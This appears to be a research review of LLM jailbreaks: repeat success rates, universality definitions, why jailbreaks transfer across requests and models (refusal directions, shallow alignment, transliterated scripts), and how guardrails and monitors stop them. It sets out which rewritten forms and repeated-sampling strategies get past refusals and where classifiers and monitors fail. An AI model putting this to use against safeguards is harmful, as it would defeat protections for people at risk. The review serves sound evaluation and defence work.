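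People usually don't know what collection a jailbreak came from, but someone who finds one can still resend it in fresh sessions and count how often it works. Three successes in three sessions rule out a success rate p below about 37% with 95% confidence, and ten out of ten rule out values below about 74%. The original success shouldn't be counted, because the prompt would have gone unnoticed if it had failed.

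### Sending successful prompts again

The most direct measurement of reuse comes from *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024). The researchers studied an automated attack that sends a model randomly varied versions of a harmful request until one succeeds, then resent each successful prompt 100 times. At temperature 1, the text prompts produced a harmful response about 30% of the time, with averages ranging from 15% on two Gemini models to 46% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The average was 25% for image attacks and 15% for audio attacks.

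Most repeat attempts failed, but 30% is still far above a fresh variation's chance of success. On GPT-4o, for example, all 500 variations failed for 44% of the requests, so the typical variation must have had a very low p. Yet variations that had succeeded once worked again 24% of the time. The formula predicts this pattern when prompts differ a lot. The fit is only approximate, because the search stopped at the first success and so contributed at most one prompt per request.

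At temperature 0, most prompts either worked nearly every time or failed nearly every time, so the decision had become almost fixed. Average success rose on all six models, but by no more than 8 percentage points, and the highest average was 52%. The decision must therefore have settled on refusal for about half of the prompts on the two Claude models and for most of the prompts on the other four.

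The likely reason is that the search had run at temperature 1, where a model sometimes gives a response that it would usually avoid. At temperature 0, the model gives its most likely response, which was a refusal for many of these prompts even though they had succeeded during the search. The same could happen to Marta, whose wording works three times in ten. Even if it got the assistant to name the butler on the first day, it would never work again if the company made the assistant always choose the more likely decision, which is to refuse.

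This comparison is also the closest thing to an experiment on how output diversity affects reuse, because lowering the temperature narrows a model's output without changing its weights. Reuse increased by 0.1 to 7.9 points at the lower temperature, as expected from the mode collapse argument. But temperature is not a safe stand-in for post-training, because post-training changes which response is most likely.

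The 30% figure may also understate how often an ordinary jailbreak works again. An attack that tries random variations and keeps the first success will keep many prompts that worked by luck, and Hughes and colleagues conclude that it exploits randomness instead of finding reliable patterns. A jailbreak that someone wrote deliberately and tried several times before sharing has already worked more than once. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may behave differently.

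### A drop that came from the judges

Monteuuis and colleagues appear to offer more recent evidence from tests of four automated attacks on five open models of 1 to 70 billion weights, with two AI judges labelling the responses. They report in their summary that an attack's success rate can drop by up to 30 percentage points when a jailbreak has to work more than once. Their detailed results show drops of 12 to 24 points when they required ten harmful verdicts in a row instead of one.

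The researchers attribute these drops entirely to randomness in the AI judge, which also samples its output and so can label the same response harmful one time and harmless the next. When they set the judge's temperature to 0, the success rate was the same for ten verdicts as for one in every configuration. If the models had been refusing on later attempts, some of the decline should have remained.

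In one of their examples, an attack produces ten responses, of which seven are plainly harmful and three are borderline, and the judge flags a borderline response half the time. With the same model and attack, judging each response once can give a success rate anywhere from 70% to 100%. If the judge has to flag a response ten times in a row, each borderline response has a 1 in 1,024 chance of counting as a success, so the rate will almost always be 70%.

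The study is therefore good evidence that a single verdict inflates success rates, but it doesn't show that jailbreaks stop working. Selecting prompts on a single pass lets in some that succeeded by luck, whatever the source of randomness in the test. When the researchers accepted a prompt only after ten harmful verdicts instead of one, the share of accepted prompts that later received ten more harmful verdicts rose by 12 to 30 percentage points.

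### What repeated attempts achieve

A prompt with a low p is unlikely to work on any one reuse but may still succeed if it is sent many times. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small model from 2023, without any jailbreak. With one response per request, their three automated judges found no successes. With 100 responses per request at a temperature of 0.8, the share of requests with at least one success was 100%, 80% or 50%, depending on the judge.

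The 100% figure came from a judge that only checks for stock refusal phrases, and some of the responses it counted as successes were incoherent. The 50% figure came from an AI judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. An informal review by hand put the figure at about 42%. Judging errors matter much more when there are many attempts, because they accumulate. A judge that wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses has a 63% chance of flagging at least one in a batch of 100.

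The results of zero and 42% are consistent, since even an average p of almost 6% could produce no successes in 50 single attempts. Nguyen and colleagues hypothesise that safety training makes harmful responses less likely without ruling them out. This fits the mathematics of reward training with a KL penalty, where the optimal model never gives a possible response a probability of exactly zero. But their experiment can't show how the risk is distributed across requests. A p of about 0.5% on every request would produce roughly 42%, and so would much higher values on 21 requests and zero on the other 29. In the first case, a request that succeeded once would almost always fail the next time, while in the second it might work quite reliably.

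Repeating the same request worked less well against the larger models that Hughes and colleagues tested. Their figures imply that 500 attempts with unchanged text succeeded on about 19% of requests for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 7% for Gemini Pro and 2.5% for GPT-4o. Varying the text raised these shares to 68%, 24% and 56%. At temperature 0, repeating the unchanged text achieved almost nothing, as one would expect if the outcome was nearly fixed at refusal.

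Feng and colleagues measured how success accumulates in more detail. They ran three automated attacks against GPT-4.1-mini and Llama-3.1-8B, with 10,000 attempts on each of 159 harmful requests, and fitted a Beta distribution for each combination of attack, model and judge. Each attempt generated a new prompt, so p here describes a method applied to a request rather than a fixed wording. Based on the fitted distributions, a method that has worked once on a request would work on it again between 9% and 78% of the time, depending on the combination.

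Two of the attacks on GPT-4.1-mini, scored by the same judge, show the trade-off between reuse and persistence in real data. The first-attempt and repeat figures below are calculated from the fitted distributions, and the last column gives the measured result.

| Attack | First attempt | Repeat after a success | At least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts written by a model trained for the purpose | 27% | 73% | 75% |
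| Random variations of the request | 15% | 39% | 93% |

The trained attacker does better on the first attempt and is much more repeatable, but the random variations overtake it by the fifteenth attempt. The trained attacker almost always succeeds on some requests and almost never on others, so further attempts add little.

When the number of attempts per request, N, is large, the share of requests that have resisted every attempt is roughly proportional to N^(−α). The fitted α was 0.16 for the trained attacker and 0.37 for the random variations, so a thousandfold increase in attempts reduces that share to about a third of its earlier value for the trained attacker and about a thirteenth for the random variations. Using 100 attempts per request, the method predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.7 points. Assuming instead that each request would keep its observed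 success rate gave an average error of 12 points, partly because this gives a request with no successes in 100 attempts no chance of ever succeeding. The Beta distribution passed the researchers' tests of fit in nine of the twelve combinations.

### Same wording or new wording

Because each attempt in that study used a new prompt, it can't separate the luck of finding a good wording from the luck of the model's sampling. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, separates them by sampling many responses to each of many variations of the same request. His model borrows from the physics of particles crossing energy barriers. At temperature T, a variation succeeds with probability

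p = exp(−A − h/T)

where A is a barrier that belongs to the request and h is an extra barrier that depends on the variation. The value of h is random and follows an exponential distribution with rate B, so a large B means that the variations differ little.

At temperature 1, averaging over the variations gives E[p] = e^(−A) · B/(B+1) and E[p²] = e^(−2A) · B/(B+2). A variation that has worked once therefore works again with probability

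e^(−A) · (B+1) / (B+2)

Biroli fitted the model to five versions of open models with 3 to 9 billion weights. The table shows what his typical fitted values imply.

| Model | A new variation works | A variation that worked once works again |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before post-training | 50% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5-7B after post-training | 1% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B after post-training | 5% | 10% |
| Llama-3.1-8B after post-training | 8% | 33% |
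| Gemma-2-9B after post-training | 5% | 5% |

A new variation of a jailbreak is about equally likely to work on Llama and Gemma, but one that has worked once is far more likely to work again on Llama, because the outcome there depends mostly on the variation. On Gemma, all the variations are about equally weak, so a success is mostly luck.

The two Qwen2.5-7B rows count against the simple mode collapse argument. Post-training made the model's responses more consistent, but the chance of a second success fell from about half to 6% because the model became more consistent in refusing. Before post-training, one success didn't change the chance of another. Afterwards, it raised that chance almost fivefold, but from a tiny baseline.

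These percentages are better for illustrating the mechanism than for measuring real danger. Biroli adjusted the strength of the variations for each model, so the rows aren't strictly comparable. The labels also came from an AI judge that flags far too many responses as harmful. In a blind audit of the smaller Qwen model's responses, people agreed with only 14% of this judge's flags, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. With the stricter judge's labels, the barriers were higher, but the model's predictions were about as accurate.

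Biroli also disputes the fixed exponent in Feng and colleagues' rule. In his data, the exponent grew with the number of attempts, from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000. After fitting both models to at most 100 variations, he predicted the share of requests on which the attack would still fail after up to 10,000. His predictions were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, and those of the Beta model by a factor of 1.7 to 1.9. This makes little difference to the chance of a second success, but it matters to a developer judging how long a model would withstand an automated attack.

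Biroli's formula predicted success rates at four new temperatures much better than a simpler version in which temperature affects the whole barrier. But the formula can't explain why some of Hughes and colleagues' prompts succeeded almost every time at temperature 0, because it only allows a lower temperature to reduce a variation's chance of success.

### What a single attempt can't measure

A single-attempt success rate reflects only the average of p. It can't predict reuse, which also depends on the variance of p, or the result of a thousand attempts, which depends on the requests with the lowest p. Rankings based on it can reverse, as they did for the two attacks on GPT-4.1-mini. Nguyen and colleagues found a larger reversal on another model, where one attack led a second by 32 points and then trailed it by 50. Between the two comparisons, they changed both how many responses each attack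 could use and how one of the attacks searched, so the number of responses may not account for the whole change.

The choice of judge can matter even more. Nguyen and colleagues tested eight attacks. Across three models, one of them had a success rate of 96% under the judge that looks for refusal phrases, but 2.7% under the AI judge that scores how specific and convincing an answer is. They reviewed 50 of one model's responses to this attack and found that 31 only restated the request in English.

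More samples help, but the number needed depends on what they are for. For one of Larsen's models, a single response matched the majority of five on 98.7% of requests at temperature 0 and on 90.3% at temperature 1. With all temperatures pooled, three responses matched the majority of twenty 95% of the time, and ten did so 98% of the time. These figures are useful to a developer who wants to know what the model usually does. They are less useful for security, because a patient attacker needs only one answer, and a request that the model refuses nineteen times out of twenty still counts as refused by majority.

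To measure reuse, testers would have to keep each prompt that succeeded, send it many times in fresh sessions, and exclude the original success from the count. They would also need a judge that labels the same response the same way every time, or they could mistake changes in the judge's labels for changes in the model's responses. Hughes and colleagues did most of this in 2024, but researchers still usually report attack success rates without a figure for reuse.

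## Why one jailbreak can work on many requests and many models

A jailbreak that works repeatedly on one request may still fail on every other. It can work across requests only if it exploits something the model does regardless of topic, and across models only if models with different weights share the weakness. Researchers have proposed several such weaknesses, and low output diversity contributes to only some of them.

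### Definitions of a universal jailbreak

A universal jailbreak is a single technique that works on a wide range of harmful requests, but organisations disagree about how wide that range must be. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reserves the term for a prompt that unblocks "an entire class of harmful behaviors". A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks one specific behaviour, and a minor jailbreak mostly unblocks requests that Anthropic blocks only as a precaution.

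In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the research nonprofit FAR.AI instead counts a jailbreak as universal if it succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain, such as biology or cybersecurity. In the accompanying technical report, *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested five domains and required a jailbreak to pass this threshold in only one.

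Suppose the company behind Marta's assistant has a test set of 100 requests for spoilers. Eighty ask for the murderer in a detective novel, and the other 20 ask about film twists, character deaths and last lines. A technique that always reveals the murderer but nothing else scores 80%, so it is universal by FAR.AI's definition. It is narrow by Anthropic's definition, because it unblocks only one behaviour. A technique that worked on 60 of the 100 requests, spread evenly over every kind of spoiler, would miss FAR.AI's threshold even though it works across the whole class.

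FAR.AI's definition is easy to apply, but the result depends on the mix of requests in the test set. Anthropic's is closer to what a developer worries about, but two people could apply it to the same jailbreak and disagree. Its wording also varies. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* asks for a technique that works "across many topics", while *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* asks for one that works "regardless of the input prompt". Read literally, the second wording would disqualify a technique that failed even once. Both Anthropic pages also require the technique to work consistently or reliably, so it must succeed repeatedly as well as broadly.

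Timm and colleagues tested 1,000 random combinations of known techniques and 500 combinations built by experts. On Grok 4.5, 63 of the random combinations and 385 of the expert ones were universal, compared with 18 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro. The random combinations tended to work in a single domain, while many more of the expert ones worked in three or more. No combination was universal on Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, but the test only covered the attacks in this toolkit. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* reports a universal jailbreak that got help with cyberattacks from GPT-5.6 Sol.

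A jailbreak that works on many requests in one domain may not work in another, because developers protect some domains much more heavily. In a FAR.AI talk, *State of Jailbreaks*, the speaker said that jailbreaking one model took about five hours for biological misuse and about ten minutes for other kinds of harm.

### Safety training that covers less ground than ability

In 2023, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt argued in *Jailbroken* that safety training generalises less widely than the abilities it is supposed to constrain. A model learns many languages, scripts and codes during pre-training. If safety training leaves some of them out, the model may understand a harmful request written in one of them without having learned to refuse it. Such a gap would affect every topic, since a request on any subject can be written in the same form. Other models would share the gap if their safety training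 left out the same forms.

Bin Safi (2026), in *Recoverable but Unused*, tested this on ten open models with 1 to 27 billion weights. Each model received 200 harmful requests in their ordinary script and in a rewritten form. An AI judge sorted the 12,000 responses. The table gives averages over the ten models, excluding the few unusable responses.

| Form of the request | Refused | On topic | Off topic |
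|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic script | 93.2% | 5.6% | 1.2% |
| Arabic in Latin letters | 25.4% | 5.0% | 64.2% |
| Hindi script | 92.5% | 5.8% | 1.4% |
| Hindi in Latin letters | 31.8% | 8.7% | 57.5% |
| Ordinary English | 98.0% | 2.0% | 0.1% |
| English with digits for some letters | 47.8% | 0.4% | 51.8% |

Refusals fell sharply, as expected from the 2023 account, but the models mostly wrote about something else instead of answering. Counting every non-refusal as a success would have made this look like a serious jailbreak. A second judge found specific, usable harmful content in only 1.0% of all responses, and the highest rate among the rewritten forms was no higher than among the ordinary ones.

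Bin Safi tested whether the models refused less often simply because they couldn't understand the rewritten text. He showed them each rewritten request with four similar meanings to choose from, and measured the probabilities of the four answer letters so that the models had no chance to refuse. Qwen3-4B picked the right meaning for 78.5% of the Arabic requests in Latin letters, compared with 25% for guessing. It refused only 5% of those requests, compared with 94% in Arabic script.

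In another experiment, five models first converted the request to its ordinary form and then answered their own version. Refusals rose in 11 of 15 combinations of model and script. Gemma-3-4B's refusal rate for Hindi requests in Latin letters rose from 34% to 86%. So the models often had enough information to refuse a request, but didn't use it when they answered directly.

This corrects the 2023 account for small models more than it refutes it. Gemma-3-27B, the largest of the ten models, had the highest rates of on-topic answers (14%) and harmful answers (4%) to requests in Arabic written in Latin letters. Bin Safi suggests that larger models may understand rewritten requests well enough to answer them, in which case the gap in safety training would matter more. Either way, low output diversity isn't the cause, because a model with widely varied responses would have the same gap if its training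 had never connected the rewritten form with refusal.

### Conflict between helpfulness and safety

Post-training rewards a model both for helping users and for refusing some requests. These aims conflict when a harmful request is phrased like something an assistant should help with.

The formula for the optimum of reward training shows how this could produce a jailbreak. Let h be the extra reward for complying because it is helpful, and s the extra reward for refusing because it is safe. The odds of complying are then

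odds under the reference model × exp((h − s) / β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to comply or refuse, and β is 0.1. For Marta's plain question, s might exceed h by 0.5, and the assistant would answer 0.7% of the time. If a different wording made h exceed s by 0.5, it would answer 99.3% of the time. A framing that raises h for any request would work on many topics, and it might work on many assistants too, because every developer trains for helpfulness.

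The same small β that reduces the diversity of a model's responses also lets a modest change in reward make compliance or refusal nearly certain. With β = 1, the two wordings would succeed 38% and 62% of the time, so both the jailbreak and the refusal would be less dependable.

The calculation assumes fully trained models and a simple sum of two rewards. There is also less direct evidence for this cause than for the others. Angell and colleagues cite the conflict as a reason to put safeguards outside the model, where a filter can judge safety without also having to be helpful, but their experiments don't isolate the conflict's effect.

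### Refusal that depends on a few internal features

As a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers for every token, known as activations. Arditi and colleagues reported in 2024 that refusal in several open models depended on a single direction in these lists. To find it, researchers average the activations for harmful prompts, subtract the average for harmless ones, and scale the result to length 1. With r for this direction and x for the activations at one point in the model, they can remove it by replacing x with

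x − (x · r) r

Removing this direction made the models answer requests that they would normally refuse, and adding more of it made them refuse even harmless requests. If refusal on every topic depends on this one direction, a prompt that weakens it could get a model to answer requests on any topic, which would make universal jailbreaks easy to explain.

In later work, Bin Safi took the refusal direction from prompts in ordinary script and removed it while models processed rewritten requests that they had previously refused. Gemma-2-9B then complied with all 17 requests in Arabic written in Latin letters, but with only 12 of 41 in English written with digits in place of letters. Llama-3.2-3B still refused all 46 English requests of this kind. Removing a random direction never had an effect. The samples are small, but something other than the usual direction seems to have produced many of these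 refusals.

Models also differ in how much their refusals depend on a few features. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) searched in stages for features that cause refusal. Switching off only those added in the third stage jailbroke a Llama model in 330 of 372 cases (89%) but a Gemma model in only 8 cases (3%). The paper also found redundant features, which can take the place of others. A prompt that suppresses a few features might therefore jailbreak one model and barely affect another.

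*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a training method that deliberately gives a model several redundant refusal directions. In a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, jailbreak prompts weakened the first five directions by 10% to 58% but did not suppress all the directions that training had produced. This supports the idea that jailbreaks work by weakening refusal signals, and that a model can have more than one such signal.

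Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) conclude in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* that different jailbreaks work through different features. They collected 10,800 jailbreak attempts that applied 35 methods to 300 harmful requests. For each of five open models, they trained probes, small classifiers that predict from the activations at the end of a prompt whether the jailbreak will succeed. On methods included in the training data, accuracy was above 80% for three models and at least 70% for the other two. When the researchers left out one method at a time and tested the probes on it, mean accuracy was typically below 70%, and many probes did worse than guessing.

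The drop in accuracy alone doesn't prove that the methods exploit different weaknesses. The median method succeeded between 2% and 26% of the time, depending on the model, while the best method for one model succeeded more than 90% of the time. Because success varied so much between methods, a probe could score well by recognising which method a prompt used. It would then fail on a new method even if all the methods exploited the same weakness.

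Kirch and colleagues used the probes to change a model's activations while it responded to plain harmful requests. This made the model more or less likely to comply, depending on the direction of the change, and the strongest changes nearly doubled the success rate. So the probes had picked up something that affects whether the model complies, not just which jailbreak method was used. The effects were larger with probes that could combine features in non-linear ways, which is evidence that a single direction isn't the full explanation.

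The findings can be consistent with each other if many kinds of prompt weaken refusal by different routes, some of which share a signal near the end. This doesn't require low output diversity, because a single internal signal can lead to refusals in many wordings.

### Refusal decided in the first few tokens

A model generates each token from the ones before it, so it is likely to continue refusing if its response opens with an apology and to continue helping if the opening is helpful. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that safety training mainly changes the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response, a weakness that researchers call shallow alignment.

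*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) traces the weakness to models' tendency to continue a response as they began it. If training makes a refusing opening likely, the rest of the refusal mostly follows, so training does little to change the later tokens. The model may then learn little about stopping once it has started to comply.

Suppose Marta's assistant gives a helpful opening to her plain question in 1% of sessions, and goes on to name the murderer in 95% of those. It then spoils the novel in 0.95% of sessions. A wording that raised the chance of a helpful opening to 90% would raise this to 85.5%, even if the 95% rate stayed the same. The same wording could work for other spoilers, because a helpful opening can be much the same whatever the topic. It could also work on other models, because they too generate text one token at a time.

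This cause is the closest to mode collapse, because a few likely openings determine the whole response. But more variety wouldn't remove the problem, since an assistant with a hundred different ways to begin a refusal would be just as vulnerable if it never switched to refusing after a helpful opening.

Work from 2025 and 2026 suggests that shallow alignment is only part of the explanation. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted, partway through a response, the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn, and examined the model's activations there. Those activations clearly separated harmful from harmless content, and the signal grew stronger as the text got longer. The model therefore still has information about harm after the opening, even when it continues to comply. As with the rewritten requests, the weakness is in how the model uses that information.

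Training can also move the decision later in the output. *ShallowDefend* (2026) describes a model that writes an assessment of the request, then a decision, then its reply. Its probabilities differed most from those of an otherwise similar model without safety training around the decision, rather than at the very start. Researchers could make the reply safer or less safe by overwriting the decision. The reply therefore still depends heavily on one point, but the model now reaches that point after assessing the request.

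### Similar models and shared jailbreaks

These weaknesses could explain transfer if different models share them. Angell and colleagues tested whether jailbreaks transfer more readily between models that represent text in similar ways. They used 20 open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 70 billion weights. They measured the strength of each of 10,329 jailbreak prompts on every model as the mean score of ten responses.

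To compare two models, the researchers gave both the same 10,000 harmless prompts and recorded the activations at the last token, about 80% of the way through the layers. For each prompt, they listed the 100 other prompts with the closest activations in each model. The models' similarity is the number of neighbour links found in both models, divided by the number found in at least one. If the models agree on 60 of every 100 neighbours, the similarity is 60/140, or 0.43. Because the prompts are harmless, the measure doesn't reflect how the models refuse.

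The researchers then measured how well a prompt's strength on one model predicted its success on another. A prompt succeeded if at least one of its ten responses scored 0.5 or more. They used the area under the ROC curve, which is the chance that a randomly chosen prompt that succeeded on the second model was stronger on the first than a randomly chosen prompt that failed, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. For each pair of models, they averaged the results from both directions.

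No pair of highly similar models had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs had strong transfer, so similarity appears to be sufficient but not necessary for strong transfer. Similarity and transfer were more closely related among models with at least 14 billion weights.

Similar models often come from the same family, though, and may share training data and safety methods. To separate these, Angell and colleagues made models more similar through distillation, which trains a student model to imitate a teacher's responses. They did this for three pairs from different families:

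- Llama-3.1 8B taught Qwen-2.5 7B.
- Qwen-2.5 7B taught Llama-3.2 3B.
- Gemma-2 27B taught Qwen-2.5 14B.

Each student trained once on its teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions. To preserve the student's safeguards, the training data also included 5,120 refusals that the student had generated in response to harmful requests. The data included none of the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

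Similarity rose early in training and then levelled off. It rose most for the Gemma and Qwen pair, from 0.28 to 0.42 (from about 44 shared neighbours in every 100 to about 59). For all three pairs, prompts that worked well on the student became more likely to succeed on the teacher. Attacks that the researchers optimised against the student also transferred better after distillation. Training a smaller Llama model to imitate a larger one barely changed their similarity, perhaps because they were already about as close as their sizes allowed.

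This is much stronger evidence than the correlation, because jailbreaks found on the students transferred better to their teachers after the students had learned to copy only harmless behaviour. Angell and colleagues infer that jailbreaks exploit flaws in how models represent text, not only gaps in safety training. The experiment supports a role for representations but doesn't rule out those gaps, since two models that represent an unusual request in the same way could both fail to refuse it because their safety training didn't cover requests like it.

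Jailbreaks also transfer from large models to much smaller ones. In *Exploring and Developing a Pre-Model Safeguard with Draft Models*, Cai, Arunasalam and colleagues (2026) generated 30,000 jailbreak prompts by attacking three large models, then sent the prompts to six small models with 125 million to 1 billion weights. Transfer rates varied, but the pattern of unsafe responses to jailbreaks was recognisably different from the pattern for harmless prompts. They used this difference to build a filter that tries a prompt on small models before it reaches the target model.

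### Attacks on text and attacks on activations

Not every attack transfers, even between similar models. Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, distinguish attacks that change a model's input from attacks that change its activations directly. They start with a model that turns an input x into activations φ(x) and combines them with weights w to give an output:

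f(x) = w · φ(x)

Two models can compute the same output from different activations. Suppose the first computes wᵀφ(x), where φ(x) is its activations on input x and w is its weights. If Q is an invertible matrix, a second model with activations Q⁻¹φ(x) and weights Qᵀw gives the same output for every input, because Q and Q⁻¹ cancel. An attack that changes x therefore works equally well on both.

An attack that adds a vector δ to the activations changes the first model's output by w · δ and the second's by w · (Qδ). These are equal only if the two sets of activations line up in the right way. If Q is a random rotation, they almost never do. For models with H numbers in their activations, the average size of the effect on the second model, as a share of the best attack's effect on the first, is approximately

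√(2 / (πH))

With 4,096 numbers, about 1.2% of the effect carries over, and half the time it goes in the wrong direction. The chance that even a tenth carries over is below three in a billion.

Real language models never compute exactly the same function, so the proof doesn't guarantee that a text jailbreak will transfer. But Gupta and colleagues found the same contrast between attacks on inputs and attacks on activations in experiments. They trained ten image classifiers that differed only in their random starting point. Attacks on the images worked about as well on new classifiers as on the ones they were made for, whereas attacks on the activations mostly failed to transfer, apart from some in the first layer. They then optimised a string of internal vectors, which no user could type, to jailbreak one language model at a time. Putting the same vectors into other models with activations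 of the same size mostly didn't increase harmful output, but the attacks did transfer between models whose activations were closely aligned.

For text, the researchers optimised wordings against two models at a time and tested them on 14 others, all able to handle images as well as text. The success rate on the other models ranged from 0% to 100%, even for a single attack, and was often higher on models built on the same language model. The distinction between changing text and changing activations may also explain why earlier researchers had failed to transfer image jailbreaks between models of this type. These models convert a picture into vectors that go straight into the language model, so changing the picture is more like changing activations than changing text.

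Angell and colleagues' similarity measure is compatible with these results. Rotating all of a model's activations doesn't change which prompts are neighbours, so two models can score as highly similar even though their activations point in different directions. A text jailbreak can transfer between them because each model converts the words into its own activations. Ordinary users of chat assistants can normally send only text, images or files, so the jailbreaks they share are mostly the kind that can transfer.

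### Same training, different weaknesses

Shared training data doesn't guarantee shared jailbreaks. Chang and colleagues tested 150 small models that all had the same safety training. The models came from 25 sets of pre-training data, with three separate pre-training runs on each set. The correlation between two models' rates of non-refusal was 0.984 when both came from the same run, 0.811 when they came from separate runs on the same data, and 0.779 when they came from runs on different data. Repeating pre-training on the same data therefore changed the models' weaknesses almost as much as pre-training on different data.

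The researchers also repeated one run twice with the same random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. The correlation across the three runs was still only 0.844. Tiny differences in the hardware's calculations may be enough to give a model its own weaknesses.

Strong jailbreaks mostly remained strong on models from a separate run, but their ranking changed. This matters more to an attacker who wants the best jailbreak than to one who wants a good one. The most effective of 91 templates on one model was also the most effective on a model from another run of the same data in only 27% of pairs, compared with 67% for models from the same run. But the tenth of prompts that worked best on one model were only about 7% less effective on a model from a separate run, which fits Angell and colleagues' finding that a jailbreak's strength predicts its transfer.

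All of these models had 1 billion weights or fewer, and the automated judge missed many refusals. It put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, but a check against human labels lowered that to 28%. Human labels for four of the models still showed that models from the same run were more alike than models from different runs. Larger models may differ less from run to run, but pre-training several of them just to compare their jailbreaks would be expensive.

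### One template on 23 models

In 2026, an independent researcher tested a single unpublished jailbreak template on 23 models from seven providers, without adjusting it for any of them. The 179 test requests came from *ClearHarm*, a set of requests that are useful only for causing harm, so a model should refuse them regardless of phrasing. They covered weapons of mass destruction, explosives and cyberattacks. An AI judge scored the responses, and only a perfect score for specific, convincing help counted as success.

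The template succeeded on 84% to 100% of requests for the nine most vulnerable models. Nineteen of the 23 models tested gave at least one fully harmful response. The newer Anthropic models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5, gave none, although the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet complied with every request.

Many of the models can reason in text about a request before they answer it. The researcher tested these models at the lowest reasoning setting the interface allowed and at a high one.

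| Model | Success with least reasoning | Success with high reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.5 | 99% | 24% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92% | 99% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 22% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 34% | 25% |
| Kimi K3 | 20% | 0% |
| Grok 4 Fast | 17% | 30% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |

Reasoning lets a model assess a request before it starts its answer, so it could help against shallow alignment, depending on what the model reasons about. Kimi K3 identified the prompt as a jailbreak attempt in at least 86% of its reasoning texts. The Gemini 2.5 models appeared to accept the request at once and use the extra text to plan a more detailed answer.

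The results for Gemini 3.1 Pro also show how much the definition of universality can matter. With the least reasoning, the template worked on 26 of 29 cyber requests (90%) but on 35 of the other 150 (23%), so it would pass FAR.AI's threshold in the cyber domain but not over the whole test set. With high reasoning, it worked on 19 of the cyber requests (66%) and would fail the threshold in the cyber domain too. Under Anthropic's definition, whether the template is universal would depend on whether cyberattacks count as a separate class.

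The comparison between providers covers whole systems, so it can't fully separate the effects of a model's training from those of its guardrails. About half of the requests to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 5 returned an empty response, probably because a filter blocked them. Haiku 4.5 never returned an empty response and still gave no harmful answers, which suggests that its training played a larger part in preventing them. However, a filter that sends a polite message would look the same as a refusal from the model.

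The researcher also removed the template's six components one at a time for some of the models, with reasoning at its lowest setting. Without one component, success fell by 98 percentage points on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but the template still worked 47% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro. All but one of the components made a difference on at least one model. Removing a component also shortened the prompt, which may account for some of the changes. Still, the results fit Kirch and colleagues' conclusion that different jailbreaks work through different features. A template that combines several techniques can work on many models even if they don't all share a single weakness.

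## What guardrails can and cannot stop

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 have identical weights. Fable 5 is for general use and has extra safeguards against misuse in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos 5 lacks some of those safeguards, and only a small number of vetted partners can use it. Since the weights are the same, the guardrails are what make Fable 5 the safer of the two.

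A guardrail controls what reaches the model or the user. Unlike safety training, it does not change how likely the model is to produce each response. The company behind Marta's assistant could add a filter that blocks any reply naming a murderer. Her roundabout wording would still get the model to name the butler three times in ten, but she would see the name only if the filter missed it.

### The layers a request passes through

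The first guardrail is access control. For example, Anthropic offers Mythos 5 to partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for organisations that defend important software. Access control depends on who the user is, so clever wording can't get around it, though a stolen account or a dishonest application for access might.

An input classifier checks a request before it reaches the model. If the classifier doesn't flag the request, the model may still refuse it because of its safety training.

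Many models reason in text before they answer, and a separate system can monitor that text. In the test of one template on 23 models, Kimi K3 usually identified the jailbreak in its reasoning, which would have given a monitor clear evidence of the attack. The Gemini 2.5 models mostly used their reasoning to plan their answers, so a monitor would have had to recognise the plan as harmful. Monitoring also depends on legible reasoning, and Anthropic describes Mythos 5's reasoning as denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models.

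An output classifier checks the reply while the model is still generating it and can cut it off partway, but it can't take back what the user has already read. During one test of Anthropic's classifiers, a bug in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged a reply. The resulting report appeared to show a universal jailbreak until the researchers found the bug.

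The last layer of guardrails is a review of stored conversations and accounts, which happens too late to prevent the first harmful answer but may prevent many more.

### What the provider can see and the model can't

A model starts each session without the text of earlier ones, but the company that runs it can keep records. Anthropic stores all traffic for Fable 5, Mythos 5 and later models of similar ability for 30 days, including traffic from business customers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the data help the company find new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests, and reduce false positives (harmless requests that a safeguard blocks). Someone who divides a harmful task among twenty sessions may send nothing alarming in any of them, so only a reviewer who can see all twenty has a chance of recognising the task.

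Linking sessions also limits what an attacker can achieve through repeated attempts. If a jailbreak gets past all the safeguards in 1% of sessions, an attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of at least one success. If the provider suspends the account after ten blocked requests, the chance falls to just under 10%, even with the same model and filters.

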